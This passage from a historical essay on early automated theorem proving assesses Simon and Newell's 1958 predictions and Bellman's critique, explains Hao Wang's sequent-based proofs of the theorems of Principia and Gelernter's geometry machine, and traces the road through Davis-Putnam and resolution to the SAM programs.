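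Bellman (1958), in *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, advised anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in his own time and country to follow what he called the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell (1958), in *Reply*, understood him to be charging that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each charge in turn.

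In the spring of 1958 nobody could show that the predictions were wrong, because they had more than nine years left to run. The Principle of Optimism is about incentives. People honour a prophet for promising great things, and by the time the promises fail they may have forgotten who made them. That is a fair reason to distrust optimistic forecasts in general, but it applies less to forecasts that give a date. Anyone could check in 1967 whether Simon and Newell had been right, and people were still checking forty years later.

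The charge of irresponsibility concerned Simon's statement, near the end of the speech, that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote Bellman's view that it was irresponsible to use these words of machines "without a careful statement as to what is meant". Bellman regarded such talk as mysticism. Simon and Newell replied that they had given no special explanation because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

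The reply was bold, but it didn't give Bellman what he had asked for. People "create" both symphonies and limericks, so the ordinary meaning of the word tells us very little about what a machine can do. Simon and Newell could have pointed to a particular result, such as the proof of 2.85, and argued that we would call a student creative for finding it. Their reply also affects what the theorem forecast means. If words like "create" keep their human meaning when applied to machines, "discover" presumably does too, and a mathematician who discovers a theorem has usually thought of the statement, not just proved someone else's.

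Simon had told the banquet that he did not aim to surprise or shock anyone. He had also honestly acknowledged that his assertions were "very strong" and that he couldn't give the detailed evidence for them there. But he went on to say that machines would be able to handle every problem to which people had applied their minds "in a visible future", a phrase that sets no date. Bellman had better grounds to complain of sensationalism in that sentence than in the four predictions.

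In the *Omni* interview, Simon credited Bellman with a sharper objection. Bellman had compared artificial intelligence researchers to people trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, who had made great progress towards the top but were not at the moon. The theorem forecast has the same difficulty. Each new theorem from chapter 2 of *Principia* was progress of a sort, but a better program for elementary logic might never have become a program for research mathematics. Simon answered that the field had been advancing steadily for 35 years, measured by the amount of research published. But that measure doesn't show whether the research was heading towards its goal, which was Bellman's question.

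### How Simon scored himself

Simon lived until 2001, and interviewers often asked him about the predictions. He gave Stewart his fullest public verdict in 1994, when he restated all four from memory. His versions differ from the printed ones:

| Subject | As printed in 1958 | As Simon restated it in 1994 | His verdict in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A computer would prove a significant theorem | Came true within ten years |
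| Chess | A computer will be world champion, unless the rules bar it | A computer would be world champion | Wrong "by a factor of four" |
| Music | Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | A computer would compose music of aesthetic interest | Came true within ten years |
| Psychology | Most theories will be programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Most theories would be programs | Came true, with room to quibble about "most" |

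The theorem prediction no longer includes "discover" or "new", the words that made it hard to fulfil. Simon didn't name the theorem he had in mind, and Stewart asked about the music instead. To support the music prediction, Simon relied on pieces that Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had composed with a computer at Illinois. He had played recordings to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing, and they found the music aesthetically interesting.

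But in the 1957 speech, just before making his predictions, Simon had said that the ILLIAC was already composing music and that a competent judge found it "aesthetically interesting". The music prediction, as he remembered it in 1994, had therefore come true before he made it. He was probably not trying to deceive anyone, since his version of the psychology prediction is stricter than the original, and someone adjusting the record in his own favour would more likely have loosened it. Still, his mistake is a good reason to score forecasts from the printed text and not from the forecaster's memory.

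Simon was more willing to admit a mistake about chess. He told Stewart that the forecast would take 40 years to come true instead of 10, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 40 years after the speech. Gobet recalled in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon* (2001) that Simon was quick to point out that 30 years instead of 10 was a rather small error factor.

Measuring errors as factors is not unreasonable for a first attempt, but it makes a ten-year forecast very loose. If being out by a factor of four is a small error, then "ten years" covers anything from two and a half years to forty. A manager at the 1957 banquet could not have planned anything on that basis. If the solution of the Robbins problem, 39 years after the speech, fulfils the theorem forecast, then by the same measure that forecast did about as well as the chess forecast. Simon could have argued this,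 but he maintained instead that the prediction had come true on time.

Simon also explained why chess had taken so long. In 1994 his "alibi", as he called it, was that he had expected such an exciting field to attract a huge increase in effort, and it hadn't. He blames the slow machines of the 1950s instead in an imaginary dinner conversation that *Astrobiology Magazine* put together from his earlier remarks and Vox (2003) reposted in *Article*. The remark has lost its original context, but he had said something similar about the field as a whole. He told *Creative Computing* (1983) that computing power had become cheap and powerful enough to make many of the field's ideas cost-effective only in the previous five or ten years.

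Slow hardware is surely part of the explanation, but it is an awkward excuse for Simon, who had said in 1957 that any large high-speed computer could have intuition and insight if someone programmed it properly. Heuristics were meant to need much less computing power than exhaustive search. If the forecast depended on a great increase in effort, he should have made that a condition.

Deep Blue's win was also weak evidence for the value of heuristics. According to Simon, a grandmaster seldom considers more than 100 possibilities at a time, while the best chess computer of 1994 could examine 50 million positions before a move. He insisted that even such a machine had to be highly selective, since it would otherwise face something like 10²⁰ positions. But Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said that it played "through sheer speed of calculation" and was not an artificial intelligence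 project in any way. Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that Simon had predicted the win but not how it would be achieved. Gobet recalled that Simon was pleased by the win but disappointed by the method.

In his 1991 autobiography, Simon used another defence. Critics had called the Logic Theorist primitive, and he conceded that other programs had become faster at finding proofs. But he wrote that he and Newell "were interested in simulating human problem solving", and not simply in showing how computers could solve hard problems. This may well be a fair description of their research, but it doesn't help the forecast. Simon had told the banquet that a computer would prove an important new theorem, not that it would prove one the way a person would, so his claim was about solving hard problems.

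Simon gave his last known verdict on the four predictions in an email. In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, asked him where he had published the one about chess. Simon's answer, in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), gave the reference and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would repeat them on the same grounds if he were in the equivalent position today, and wrote in brackets that "Some people never seem to learn", presumably as a joke at his own expense.

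### Were the predictions really goals?

A sympathetic reader might say that such predictions shouldn't be scored, because their purpose is to give researchers something to aim at. Acquisition Talk similarly argues that optimism can motivate people to take on big problems they would otherwise avoid. This argument has some merit. Computer chess did benefit from having a definite target that everyone understood, but it would have been a good target even if Simon had given no date for reaching it.

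The theorem forecast was much less suitable as a goal. A researcher in 1958 would not have known which theorem to try to prove, or who would decide whether it was important enough. There is also little sign that the predictions directed research as Simon hoped. By his own account, the extra effort on chess never came. Most researchers in theorem proving abandoned heuristics, as he later complained to Colton.

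Missing a goal also has different consequences from getting a forecast wrong. A researcher who tries to find a new theorem and fails may still learn a lot, but a company that reorganises itself around a machine that arrives thirty years late has wasted its money. Acquisition Talk praises optimism but also warns that it could be dangerous to fix plans or reorganise institutions on the strength of such hopes. Simon told an audience of professional planners what would happen and when.

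Simon himself didn't use this defence of the theorem forecast when Stewart asked whether he backed down on his predictions. He said no, and that he had been wrong only about chess. In 1998 he referred Rapaport to the original article for the reasons behind the predictions. The article cites the working programs and the speed of research.

Thirty years later, Simon (1987) addressed the same profession again in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, an article for the journal *Interfaces*. He wrote that the success of operations research and management science should raise the fields' aspirations, and urged them to adopt the tools of artificial intelligence for the ill-structured, non-quantitative decisions that top managers face. He had told the banquet in 1957 that computers were about to help with these same decisions.

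## Hao Wang's proofs of the logic theorems in Principia, 1958 to 1960

In the summer of 1958, a few months after Simon and Newell's forecast appeared in print, the logician Hao Wang wrote three programs at an IBM laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York. The first took less than half a minute of calculation to prove all 52 theorems on which Newell and colleagues had tested the Logic Theorist. Wang had picked a system of logic in which the search for a proof always ends, usually quickly, and the program did not imitate the way people look for proofs.

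Wang had been thinking about theorem-proving machines since 1953. He recalled in *Computation, Logic, Philosophy* that Burroughs hired him as a research engineer but did not let him use the only computer there and discouraged him from taking a course for electronics technicians. IBM gave him access to an IBM 704, and he learned to program it during the long summer before term began at Oxford. The machine proved 220 theorems in three minutes, and his report on the results, *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, opens with a joke about the fairy-tale tailor who killed seven flies at one blow.

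### Sequents and the eleven rules

Much of the Logic Theorist's difficulty came from detachment. To prove a goal B by this rule, the program had to find a statement A that leads to B, and A can be of any length. In the 1930s the logicians Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen introduced systems of logic that do without detachment. In these systems, roughly speaking, no step is more complex than the proof's conclusion, so a program that works backwards only has to look at pieces of the statement it is trying to prove.

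In Wang's version, each line of a proof is a sequent, two lists of statements with an arrow between them, such as "A, B → C, D". A sequent means that if everything on the left is true, at least one thing on the right is true. Either list can be empty, so "→ C, D" means "C or D".

The propositional calculus needs eleven rules. The initial rule applies to sequents that contain only single letters, with no connectives. Such a sequent is a theorem exactly when some letter occurs on both sides. "P, Q → Q, R" is a theorem, for example, because Q cannot be true on the left and false on the right. The other ten rules deal with the five connectives, one rule for each side of the arrow. The program uses them backwards, to take connectives out:

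| Statement | If it is on the left | If it is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| not A | move A to the right | move A to the left |
| A and B | write A, B | split into two lines, one with A and one with B |
| A or B | split into two lines, one with A and one with B | write A, B |
| A implies B | split into two lines, one with B on the left and one with A on the right | put A on the left and B on the right |
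| A if and only if B | split into two lines, one with both on the left and one with both on the right | split into two lines, one with A on the left and B on the right, and one the other way round |

These rules follow from the meanings of the connectives. "A or B" on the left splits the line because anyone who argues from "A or B" has to cover both cases. "Not A" changes sides because "if not A, then B" means the same as "A or B".

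The program always removes the leftmost connective. Here is theorem 2.45, "if not (P or Q), then not P", with an arrow in place of the main "if … then":

1. not (P or Q) → not P
2. → not P, P or Q ("not" on the left)
3. P → P or Q ("not" on the right)
4. P → P, Q ("or" on the right)

P is now on both sides, so the theorem is proved. The same four lines, read from the bottom up, are an ordinary proof that starts from the initial rule and ends with the theorem.

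Theorem 5.21, "if not P and not Q, then P if and only if Q", takes a little longer because the proof branches:

1. → (not P and not Q) implies (P if and only if Q)
2. not P and not Q → P if and only if Q
3. not P, not Q → P if and only if Q
4. not Q → P if and only if Q, P
5. → P if and only if Q, P, Q
6. P → Q, P, Q (first branch of line 5)
7. Q → P, P, Q (second branch of line 5)

Line 6 has P on both sides and line 7 has Q on both sides, which completes the proof. The rules also give a short proof of theorem 2.13, "P or not-not-not-P", which the Logic Theorist could never have proved. One step breaks up the "or", three more remove the "not"s, and the result is "P → P".

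### Why the search always ends

Every step removes one connective from a line and adds none. A line with ten connectives is therefore reduced to single letters after at most ten steps along any branch, and the program can then check each final line with the initial rule.

If one of the final lines has no letter that appears on both sides, the original statement is not a theorem, and that line provides a counterexample. For example, the statement "if P or Q, then P" becomes the sequent "P or Q → P", which splits into "P → P", which has P on both sides, and "Q → P", which has no letter in common. The original statement fails when the left side of "Q → P" is true and the right side is false, that is, when Q is true and P is false. The method is therefore a decision procedure, like truth tables, but it also produces a proof of every theorem it is given.

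Wang's Program I was about 1,000 lines long and read each statement from a punched card. The first five chapters of *Principia* contain just over 200 propositional theorems. Wang's system has no axioms of its own, so he gave the program the book's axioms and definitions to prove as well, which brought the total to about 220. The run took 37 minutes, with less than three minutes spent on calculation and the rest on reading cards and printing.

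Program I proved theorem 2.45 in about three seconds, including printing, while the Logic Theorist had needed 12 minutes. It proved theorem 2.31, which the Logic Theorist had failed to prove, in about six seconds. The IBM 704 was faster than the JOHNNIAC, but not 240 times faster, so most of the improvement must have come from the method. Program I also proved every theorem from scratch, so the order of the theorems in the book, which had helped the Logic Theorist so much, made no difference.

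### A proof of 16,000 lines

Wang also published an example on which his method does badly, a theorem with 13 occurrences of "if and only if" and only three different letters. "If and only if" splits a line in two whichever side of the arrow it is on, so each occurrence doubles the number of branches, and the complete proof has 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 lines. Wang estimated that printing it would take about five hours. The program needed just under 30 minutes without printing.

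A truth table for the same theorem has only eight rows, because repeated letters add no rows. The length of Wang's proofs depends on the number of connectives, counting repeats. With ten more occurrences of "if and only if", the half-hour calculation would take about three weeks.

The program needed little memory because it finished one branch before starting the next, and it never had to store more than 13 unprocessed lines. Wang acknowledged that the procedure could be inefficient for long statements, and mentioned that three colleagues at IBM, Dunham, Fridshal and Sward, had a much faster test for the propositional calculus alone. He kept his own method because, unlike truth tables, it can be extended to the predicate calculus.

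The theorems in *Principia* are so short that they hardly reveal this weakness. The longest propositional theorem has 36 symbols. The 220 theorems are good evidence that Wang's method beats the Logic Theorist's on short statements, but little evidence of how either would do on long ones.

### A program that chose its own theorems

With Program II, Wang tried to make a machine select theorems as well as prove them. The program first formed all 651 six-symbol formulas using the letters P, Q and R, of which 362 were copies of others with the letters renamed. It then combined the formulas in pairs, made up to four sequents from each pair, and tested all the sequents with the method of Program I. This produced more theorems than Wang wanted to analyse.

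To avoid trivial theorems, the program skipped sequents that differed from others only in their letters, pairs in which one formula was already a theorem, and most combinations of a formula with itself. About half a million sequents remained, of which about one in 14 was a theorem. The full experiment would have taken about 40 hours of machine time.

The sample Wang printed shows what was wrong with the output. One theorem, "if (P implies P) and P, then (P or P) and P", is a long way of writing "if P, then P".

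Wang worked out why so many of the sequents were theorems. Each sequent amounts to an "or" between two formulas, and "or" is true in three cases out of four, so the chance that all eight rows of a three-letter truth table are true is (3/4)⁸, or about one in ten. If each row were equally likely to be true or false, the chance would be only one in 256. Wang's principles of triviality lowered the one-in-ten chance only to one in 14.

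Wang suggested some better tests, such as discarding any theorem that comes from another by swapping equivalent expressions. He also proposed defining a "deep" theorem as a short formula that has only long proofs. This fits many famous theorems, which are easy to state and hard to prove, but the length of a proof depends on the system. The theorem with 13 "if and only if"s needs 16,383 lines under Wang's rules but only eight rows in a truth table, and nobody would call it deep. Wang thought that selecting interesting theorems in more advanced fields would be difficult in a quite different way.

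### Adding "for all" and "there exists"

Program III was for the predicate calculus with equality, which takes up the next five chapters of *Principia*. It used four more rules. If "for all x" is on the right of the arrow, the program has to prove something about every x, so it replaces x with a new name, such as S, about which it assumes nothing. It does the same with "there is an x" on the left, where S names the thing that exists. If "for all x" is on the left, the program can apply it to anything, and if "there is an x" is on the right, any example will do, so in both cases the program writes a numeral as a blank to fill in later.

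Theorem 11.26 is a good illustration. If we read its predicate as "admires", it states that if someone admires everyone, then everyone has an admirer:

1. someone admires everyone → everyone has an admirer
2. S admires everyone → everyone has an admirer
3. S admires 1 → everyone has an admirer
4. S admires 1 → someone admires T
5. S admires 1 → 2 admires T

If T fills blank 1 and S fills blank 2, both sides become "S admires T", and the initial rule applies.

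Program III tried each possible way of filling the blanks until it found the right one. Theorem 11.21 has three names and three blanks, which gives 27 possibilities. On theorem 11.501 the program printed 15 lines in quick succession and then paused for over two minutes, "as if it were thinking hard", before it printed the answer. Wang saw that it would be quicker to look for the same predicate on both sides of the arrow and fill the blanks so that the two matched, which he described as a simple strategy.

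Wang again counted axioms and definitions as theorems, which made 158 in these chapters. Program III proved 139 of them in about an hour. He traced all 19 failures:

| Theorems missed | Cause |
|---|---|
| 8 | the program replaced the same variable differently in different places |
| 4 | it removed "for all" and "there is" before it had split the problem into smaller ones |
| 7 | the statement needed rearranging first, for example from "for all x, A and B" to "for all x, A, and for all x, B" |

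These were easy to fix, but Richard Goldberg, at another IBM laboratory, found a flaw in the method itself. His example amounts to "if everyone admires U, then there is someone whom both Y and Z admire". This is true, since both admire U. But the program had only one blank for "everyone", and the proof requires that blank to be Y and Z at the same time. Wang fixed this by letting the program use a statement about everyone once for each name.

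Wang wrote an improved program in the summer of 1959, and in November he added a note to his paper saying that it had proved all 158 theorems in about four minutes. According to Wang, the program proved more than 350 theorems in 8.4 minutes, including the propositional ones, and printed about 110 pages of proofs.

Wang was surprised that Program III proved theorem 13.3 by propositional rules alone, because Whitehead and Russell had used theorems of the predicate calculus to prove it. He suspected a mistake in the program, but when he looked at the theorem more closely, he found that the program was right. In his notation, the theorem states that if Gy or not Gy, then "Gx or not Gx" holds if and only if "x = y or x ≠ y" does. All three parts have the form "A or not A", so they are true whatever G, x and y are. As with the Logic Theorist's proof of 2.85, a program had found a simpler proof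 than Whitehead and Russell's, though neither theorem mattered much to mathematicians.

### An easier test than it looked

Wang's program proved every theorem in these chapters. He discovered that they all belong to a part of the predicate calculus that has a fairly simple decision procedure. Church and Turing had proved that the predicate calculus as a whole has no decision procedure, but their result does not apply to this part.

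Wang called this part the AE predicate calculus, with A for "all" and E for "exists". A statement belongs to it if one can rewrite it so that no "there is" comes before a "for all". The program can then introduce all the names without knowing what will go into the blanks. Because the number of names is finite, there are finitely many ways to fill the blanks, and the search must end.

By contrast, the statement "if everyone admires someone, then someone admires everyone" is not always true, since everyone might admire only themselves. It has the same form as one of Wang's examples. The left side becomes "1 admires f(1)", where f(1) is whoever 1 admires. Filling the blank with S produces a new person, f(S), who can fill the blank in turn to give f(f(S)), and so on without end. The right side becomes "2 admires g(2)", where g(2) is an arbitrary person introduced after 2. We can see that a name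 beginning with f will never match one beginning with g, but a program that just keeps filling blanks will never stop. A better program could recognise this case, but Church's and Turing's result means that no program can recognise all such cases.

No theorem of the predicate calculus in *Principia* would have put a program in this position. Wang called the finding "rather surprising". Only seven of the 158 theorems needed even a simple rearrangement to fit the method. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, he described a procedure for the whole predicate calculus, which he had not yet programmed.

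Wang stopped programming in the autumn of 1959 and turned to statements that begin "for all x there is a y such that for all z". He expected to find a method for deciding whether such a statement contradicts itself, but in 1961 he proved, with help from his student A. S. Kahr, that no such method exists.

In a lecture published in 1984, Wang said he was encouraged by his discovery about *Principia*, which he thought suggested that most of the theorems people have discovered are among the easier ones to prove, even for a machine. This is a lot to infer from five chapters of one book. Whitehead and Russell included these theorems as tools for the rest of *Principia*, and such tools are likely to be simple. A fairer sample would have included some theorems that took mathematicians years to prove.

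### The chicken and the butcher's knife

Wang was scathing about the Logic Theorist. He wrote that there was no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, yet the impression was that Newell, Shaw and Simon had "failed even to kill the chicken" with theirs.

Wang objected mainly to the comparison with the British Museum algorithm. He thought it "hardly just" to argue that heuristics were better than algorithms by choosing such an inefficient algorithm. His own procedure was just as automatic, and it proved theorem 2.45 in less than a quarter of a second, not counting input and output.

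Newell and colleagues had explained that they did not use truth tables because a truth table is not a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. Wang replied that he could not see why his own proof of theorem 2.45 was any less acceptable as a proof. It is certainly a proof, but not in the system of *Principia*, since it doesn't start from the book's axioms or use detachment. Newell and colleagues had set themselves a harder task, but whether that counts in their favour depends on whether they had a good reason to choose it.

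Wang also objected to the word "heuristic". It was supposed to mean the art of discovery, but people often used it for any partial method without a guarantee, and he thought this made ordinary programming tricks sound more impressive than they were. He would have preferred "strategy". He did not reject such methods altogether, but advised leaving them until researchers reached problems with no efficient algorithm, such as those in the full predicate calculus or number theory.

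Wang expected the objection that his comparison was unfair because the two approaches were "basically different". He agreed that they were, but could not help feeling that the comparison still revealed "a fundamental inadequacy" in the other approach.

Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at MIT, took up that objection later in 1960 in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He called some of Wang's criticisms "misdirected" because Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who created the Logic Theorist, cared less about these theorems than about how to solve difficult problems in general. He suggested that they had perhaps not known of any reasonably efficient exhaustive method. He also pointed out that Wang's version of the problems, though logically equivalent, was much simpler in form.

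Minsky's technical criticism was more serious. Wang's program could not use earlier results, so Minsky was sure that its performance would fall off rapidly once problems reached a certain complexity. And because the program did so well on the theorems in *Principia*, Wang had never had to decide when a program should abandon a line of attack. Minsky expected this question to come up again as soon as anyone tried real mathematics.

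Wang's 16,383-line proof supports Minsky's first point, which Wang had partly conceded. He wrote that in more advanced fields a machine could probably not avoid using theorems it had already proved, but that computers often calculate a known result faster than they can look it up. The Logic Theorist's slow proof of theorem 2.48, with every earlier theorem in memory, supports Wang's claim about lookup, since stored results are useful only if the program can tell which ones it needs.

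Newell and colleagues had tried several devices to improve the Logic Theorist, including the similarity test, a test for picking out the easier subproblems, and a way of learning which theorems had been most useful. Minsky also admitted that these devices, alone or together, had not greatly improved the program's general efficiency, which doesn't help the case for heuristics. If he was right, the Logic Theorist owed much of its success to working backwards from the goal, and Wang's program did that too.

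Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, granted that Wang's program had performed "much better" than his own, the Logic Theorist. He said that researchers in artificial intelligence had defended the Logic Theorist by stressing that they wanted to find out how humans would solve such problems. Wang had followed standard engineering practice, which is to study a problem thoroughly, find the best solution and then program it. Newell wrote that giving a computer "half-baked, unanalyzed rules" seemed odd or even frivolous from that point of view, but that a psychologist studying how people manage with such rules has good reason to do it.

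This defence of the program is sound and fits the purpose that Newell and Simon stated in 1957. But the comparison with the British Museum algorithm was about efficiency, and on that point Wang had the stronger argument. In his 1984 lecture, Wang wrote that his work had "refuted conclusively" their claims against automatic procedures. That is fair for theorem 2.45 and the theorems near it, but not for heuristics in general, because Wang had tested his programs only on problems for which a good algorithm was available.

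Wang was unhappy with how others used his results. Hubert Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum, two well-known critics of artificial intelligence, cited his propositional proofs to embarrass Newell, Shaw and Simon. He thought they missed the central point, which was how easily the theorems of the predicate calculus had been proved. Specialists in theorem proving recognized this, and in 1983 they awarded him their first "milestone" prize, partly for the 1959 program.

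According to Newell, the argument between heuristics and algorithms died down in the mid-1960s, partly because the distinction is hard to make precise. It depends on the problem and what the user knows about it, as well as on the program. For example, Wang designed Program III as a decision procedure, but until he corrected it, it was a partial method that often worked but guaranteed nothing, which is how Wang himself described a heuristic.

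The two sides were closer than the remark about the chicken suggests. Minsky thought that a program for real mathematics would have to combine Wang's mathematical sophistication with the heuristic sophistication of Newell, Shaw and Simon. Wang had published a similar view six months earlier, in April 1960, writing that heuristic methods would gradually become part of the new branch of logic he hoped to found.

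## Gelernter's 1960 forecast and what had been proved by 1967

In early spring 1959, a few months after Wang's first programs had run, another IBM 704 proved a theorem from school geometry. Herbert Gelernter, a young physicist at IBM, led the work. His program had roughly 20,000 instructions, about twenty times as many as Wang's Program I. Gelernter, J. R. Hansen and Donald Loveland described it in *Empirical explorations of the geometry theorem machine*, published on 3 May 1960. By then the machine had solved a large number of problems from high-school textbooks and final examinations.

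Newell and Simon had given up on geometry in 1955 because a program would have had to handle diagrams. Gelernter gave his program a diagram for each problem, which the program used to guide its search.

### Searching with a figure

Like the Logic Theorist, the geometry program worked backwards from the goal. To prove that two segments are equal, for example, it could look for two triangles with those segments as matching sides and try to prove the triangles congruent (the same shape and size). Three pairs of equal sides are enough to prove congruence, so each of those equalities became a subgoal.

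Subgoals of this kind multiply quickly. A figure with six labelled points has 15 segments, and so 105 possible statements that one segment equals another. Most are false, and any time a program spends trying to prove those is wasted.

Gelernter's program had the coordinates of every point in the figure, so it could measure the figure. Suppose a problem gives a triangle ABC with AB = AC, and the figure puts A at (0, 4), B at (−3, 0) and C at (3, 0). Then AB and AC are both 5 units long and BC is 6. If the subgoal "AB = BC" comes up, the program can discard it because it is false in this figure, and anything that follows from the premises must hold in every figure that satisfies them.

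The Logic Theorist's similarity test could discard a theorem that a proof needed. The diagram test will not do this if the figure satisfies the premises and the measurements are accurate, but it can let through statements that don't follow from the premises. If BC had also happened to be 5 units long, "AB = BC" would have passed the test and the program might have spent time on it, but it would still have had to find a proof.

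In logic, a model of a set of premises is a particular case in which they all hold, and Gelernter's figures are models in this sense. In *The Use of Models in Automatic Theorem-Proving*, Reiter (1972) took the geometry machine as a prototype and worked out how a prover could use any kind of model, in geometry or outside it.

### A proof that Pappus had

The theorem that made the program famous states that if AB = AC in triangle ABC, the angles at B and C are equal. According to ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012), this is the fifth proposition in Book I of Euclid's *Elements*, and Euclid's proof is quite complicated because he extends two sides of the triangle and draws further lines. A simpler proof, popular more recently, bisects the angle at A and compares the two halves of the triangle.

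Working backwards, one can do without any extra lines:

1. The goal is that the angle at B equals the angle at C.
2. Two angles are equal if they are matching angles of congruent triangles. The figure has only one triangle, so the only candidates are ABC and the same triangle read the other way round, ACB.
3. Their sides match: AB = AC by the premise, AC = AB for the same reason, and BC = CB because they are the same segment.
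4. The triangles are therefore congruent, and the angle at B in the first matches the angle at C in the second.

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby credited Gelernter's program with discovering this proof, and wrote that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had failed to notice it. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, in about AD 300, though he mistakenly called the theorem the first in Euclidean geometry. People continued to repeat the claim that the machine had found a new proof. *From Pappus to today* (Deakin, 1990) quotes a writer who asked why none of the millions of children who had learned the usual proof had found the computer's "simple, new proof for themselves".

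A rediscovery would still have some value if the program made it without help, but this proof is easier for a machine to find than for a schoolchild. A program that works only with the given triangle has almost nothing to try except comparing the triangle with itself, whereas a child who has learned to draw extra lines has many other options.

### Number theory in three years

The 1960 paper also contained a forecast, which Dreyfus quotes. Gelernter and his colleagues recalled that the dominant opinion three years earlier had been that the geometry machine would not exist by 1960. They wrote that almost no expert would now dispute that computers "will be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years hence".

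Gelernter's forecast was more modest than Simon and Newell's. The theorems had to be interesting, but they didn't have to be important or new, and the machine didn't have to discover them. A program that proved there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid knew, would probably have been enough. But the forecast was easier to check, because it specified a branch of mathematics and allowed only three years.

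The three years ended in May 1963 without such a proof. The anthology *Computers and Thought* reprinted the paper that same year. In December 1965 Dreyfus called the forecast the first prediction "sufficiently short-range to have already been totally discredited". It was correct only if calculations count as proofs. Computers had been proving that particular enormous numbers are prime since the early 1950s, and each such result is a theorem of number theory, so by that standard the forecast had already come true when it was made.

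The argument for the forecast was that sceptics had been wrong about the previous three years. That is a reason to discount the sceptics, but it is little help in estimating how much harder number theory is than school geometry, and number theory is much harder in two respects.

Number theory has no test that rejects false subgoals quite as well as the diagram does in geometry, where one carefully drawn figure exposes most false equalities immediately. A program can test a subgoal on small numbers and discard it if it fails, but a false statement may pass many tests. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41².

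The other is induction, the standard way to prove something about all whole numbers. One proves the statement for the first number, then shows that whenever it holds for a number, it holds for the next. Often this works only for a stronger statement than the one wanted. Take the claim that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a square. Knowing only that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is some square doesn't help with the next sum, but if we know it is 4², we can add 9 and get 5². So the way to prove the claim is to prove the more precise one that the sum is n², and a program that works backwards by matching the goal with known theorems has no obvious way of finding that stronger statement.

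Number theory also has no decision procedure, whereas elementary geometry has one, because coordinates turn its statements into the algebra that Tarski's procedure covers. This was probably the smallest difficulty. Wang had pointed out in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* that a particular question in an undecidable field is often easier to settle than one in a decidable field, even for a machine.

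### From instances to resolution

While Gelernter worked on geometry, several logicians were writing programs for the whole predicate calculus. Paul Gilmore had one running at IBM by 1960. That year Martin Davis, who had programmed Presburger's procedure in 1954, published a method with the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

Both methods look for a contradiction. The program takes the axioms, adds the denial of the theorem, and replaces the variables with particular names. The resulting statements, called instances, belong to the propositional calculus, so the program can test them as Wang's Program I did or in another way. If they contradict one another, the denial is false and the theorem is proved. If not, the program makes more instances and tests again. Herbrand had shown in 1930 that for any genuine theorem, some finite collection of instances is contradictory, so the search will eventually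 succeed.

Gilmore's test for contradictions was very slow. On one problem it ran for 21 minutes on an IBM 704 without an answer, and Davis and Putnam then solved the problem by hand in half an hour with their own test. *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving* (Davis, Logemann and Loveland, 1962) described trial runs of a modified version of their test on the IBM 704 at New York University, where Loveland had moved from the geometry project. The program first looked for statements that could be true in only one way and simplified the rest accordingly. When none were left, it picked a letter and worked through two cases, one with the letter true and one with it false.

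The number of instances was the worse problem, and a faster test doesn't reduce it. Argonne National Laboratory (1986) wrote out an algebra problem as a test for provers. It has 14 named elements, and one of its axioms has six variables. Substituting the elements for the variables gives that axiom alone 14⁶, or about 7.5 million, instances, and a proof needs only a few of them.

In 1965 the logician John Alan Robinson published a rule of inference, resolution, that avoids making instances blindly. It applies to statements whose parts are joined by "or". If one statement contains A and another contains "not A", the rule joins what is left of the two. For example, from "A or B" and "not A or C" it gives "B or C". The two A's don't have to be identical at first, because the program finds the most general substitution that makes them match.

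Here is a refutation that proves that every number n is less than (n + 1) + 1:

1. not (x < y), or not (y < z), or x < z (an axiom: if x < y and y < z, then x < z)
2. x < x + 1 (an axiom)
3. not (n < (n + 1) + 1) (the denial of the theorem, for some particular n)
4. not (n < y), or not (y < (n + 1) + 1) (from 1 and 3, with n for x and (n + 1) + 1 for z)
5. not (n + 1 < (n + 1) + 1) (from 2 and 4, with n + 1 for y)
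6. a contradiction (from 2 and 5, with n + 1 for x in line 2)

In line 4, y is still a variable, because nothing has yet determined its value. It gets a value only in line 5, when the program matches "n < y" with "x < x + 1". A program that made instances first would have had to guess that value. Even if it had used only the terms the proof needs, which are n, n + 1 and (n + 1) + 1, it would have made 27 instances of line 1, of which the proof uses one.

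Resolution became the basis of most later automatic provers. It is complete, meaning that if the statements contradict one another, some series of resolutions ends in a contradiction. But it also allows many steps that do not help to reach one. For example, line 1 can be resolved with itself to give a chain of three inequalities, then four, and so on for ever. Resolution therefore dealt with the problem of guessing names but left open the question Minsky had raised in 1960 of how a program should decide which approaches to abandon.

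### SAM's lemma

The closest thing to an important new theorem in Simon and Newell's ten years came from a program that worked with a mathematician. Applied Logic Corporation, a small company in Princeton, developed it between 1963 and 1966 as the last of five programs called SAM, for "semi-automated mathematics". *CRT-Aided Semi-Automated Mathematics* (Bennett, Easton and colleagues, 1967), the final report to the US Air Force, describes the program. A mathematician watched formulas appear on a screen as the program derived them. With a light pen and a keyboard, he could stop it, delete formulas that seemed distracting, and add new ones. Bennett and colleagues wrote that this was like watching "a powerful but very different kind of mathematician" think.

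SAM V used resolution, but its strength was handling equations. It ranked expressions by a fixed order of simplicity and used each equation to replace the more complicated side with the simpler one. It discarded any new formula that it could simplify to something trivial using the formulas it already had. This filtered out some of the kind of trivial theorems that had swamped Wang's Program II.

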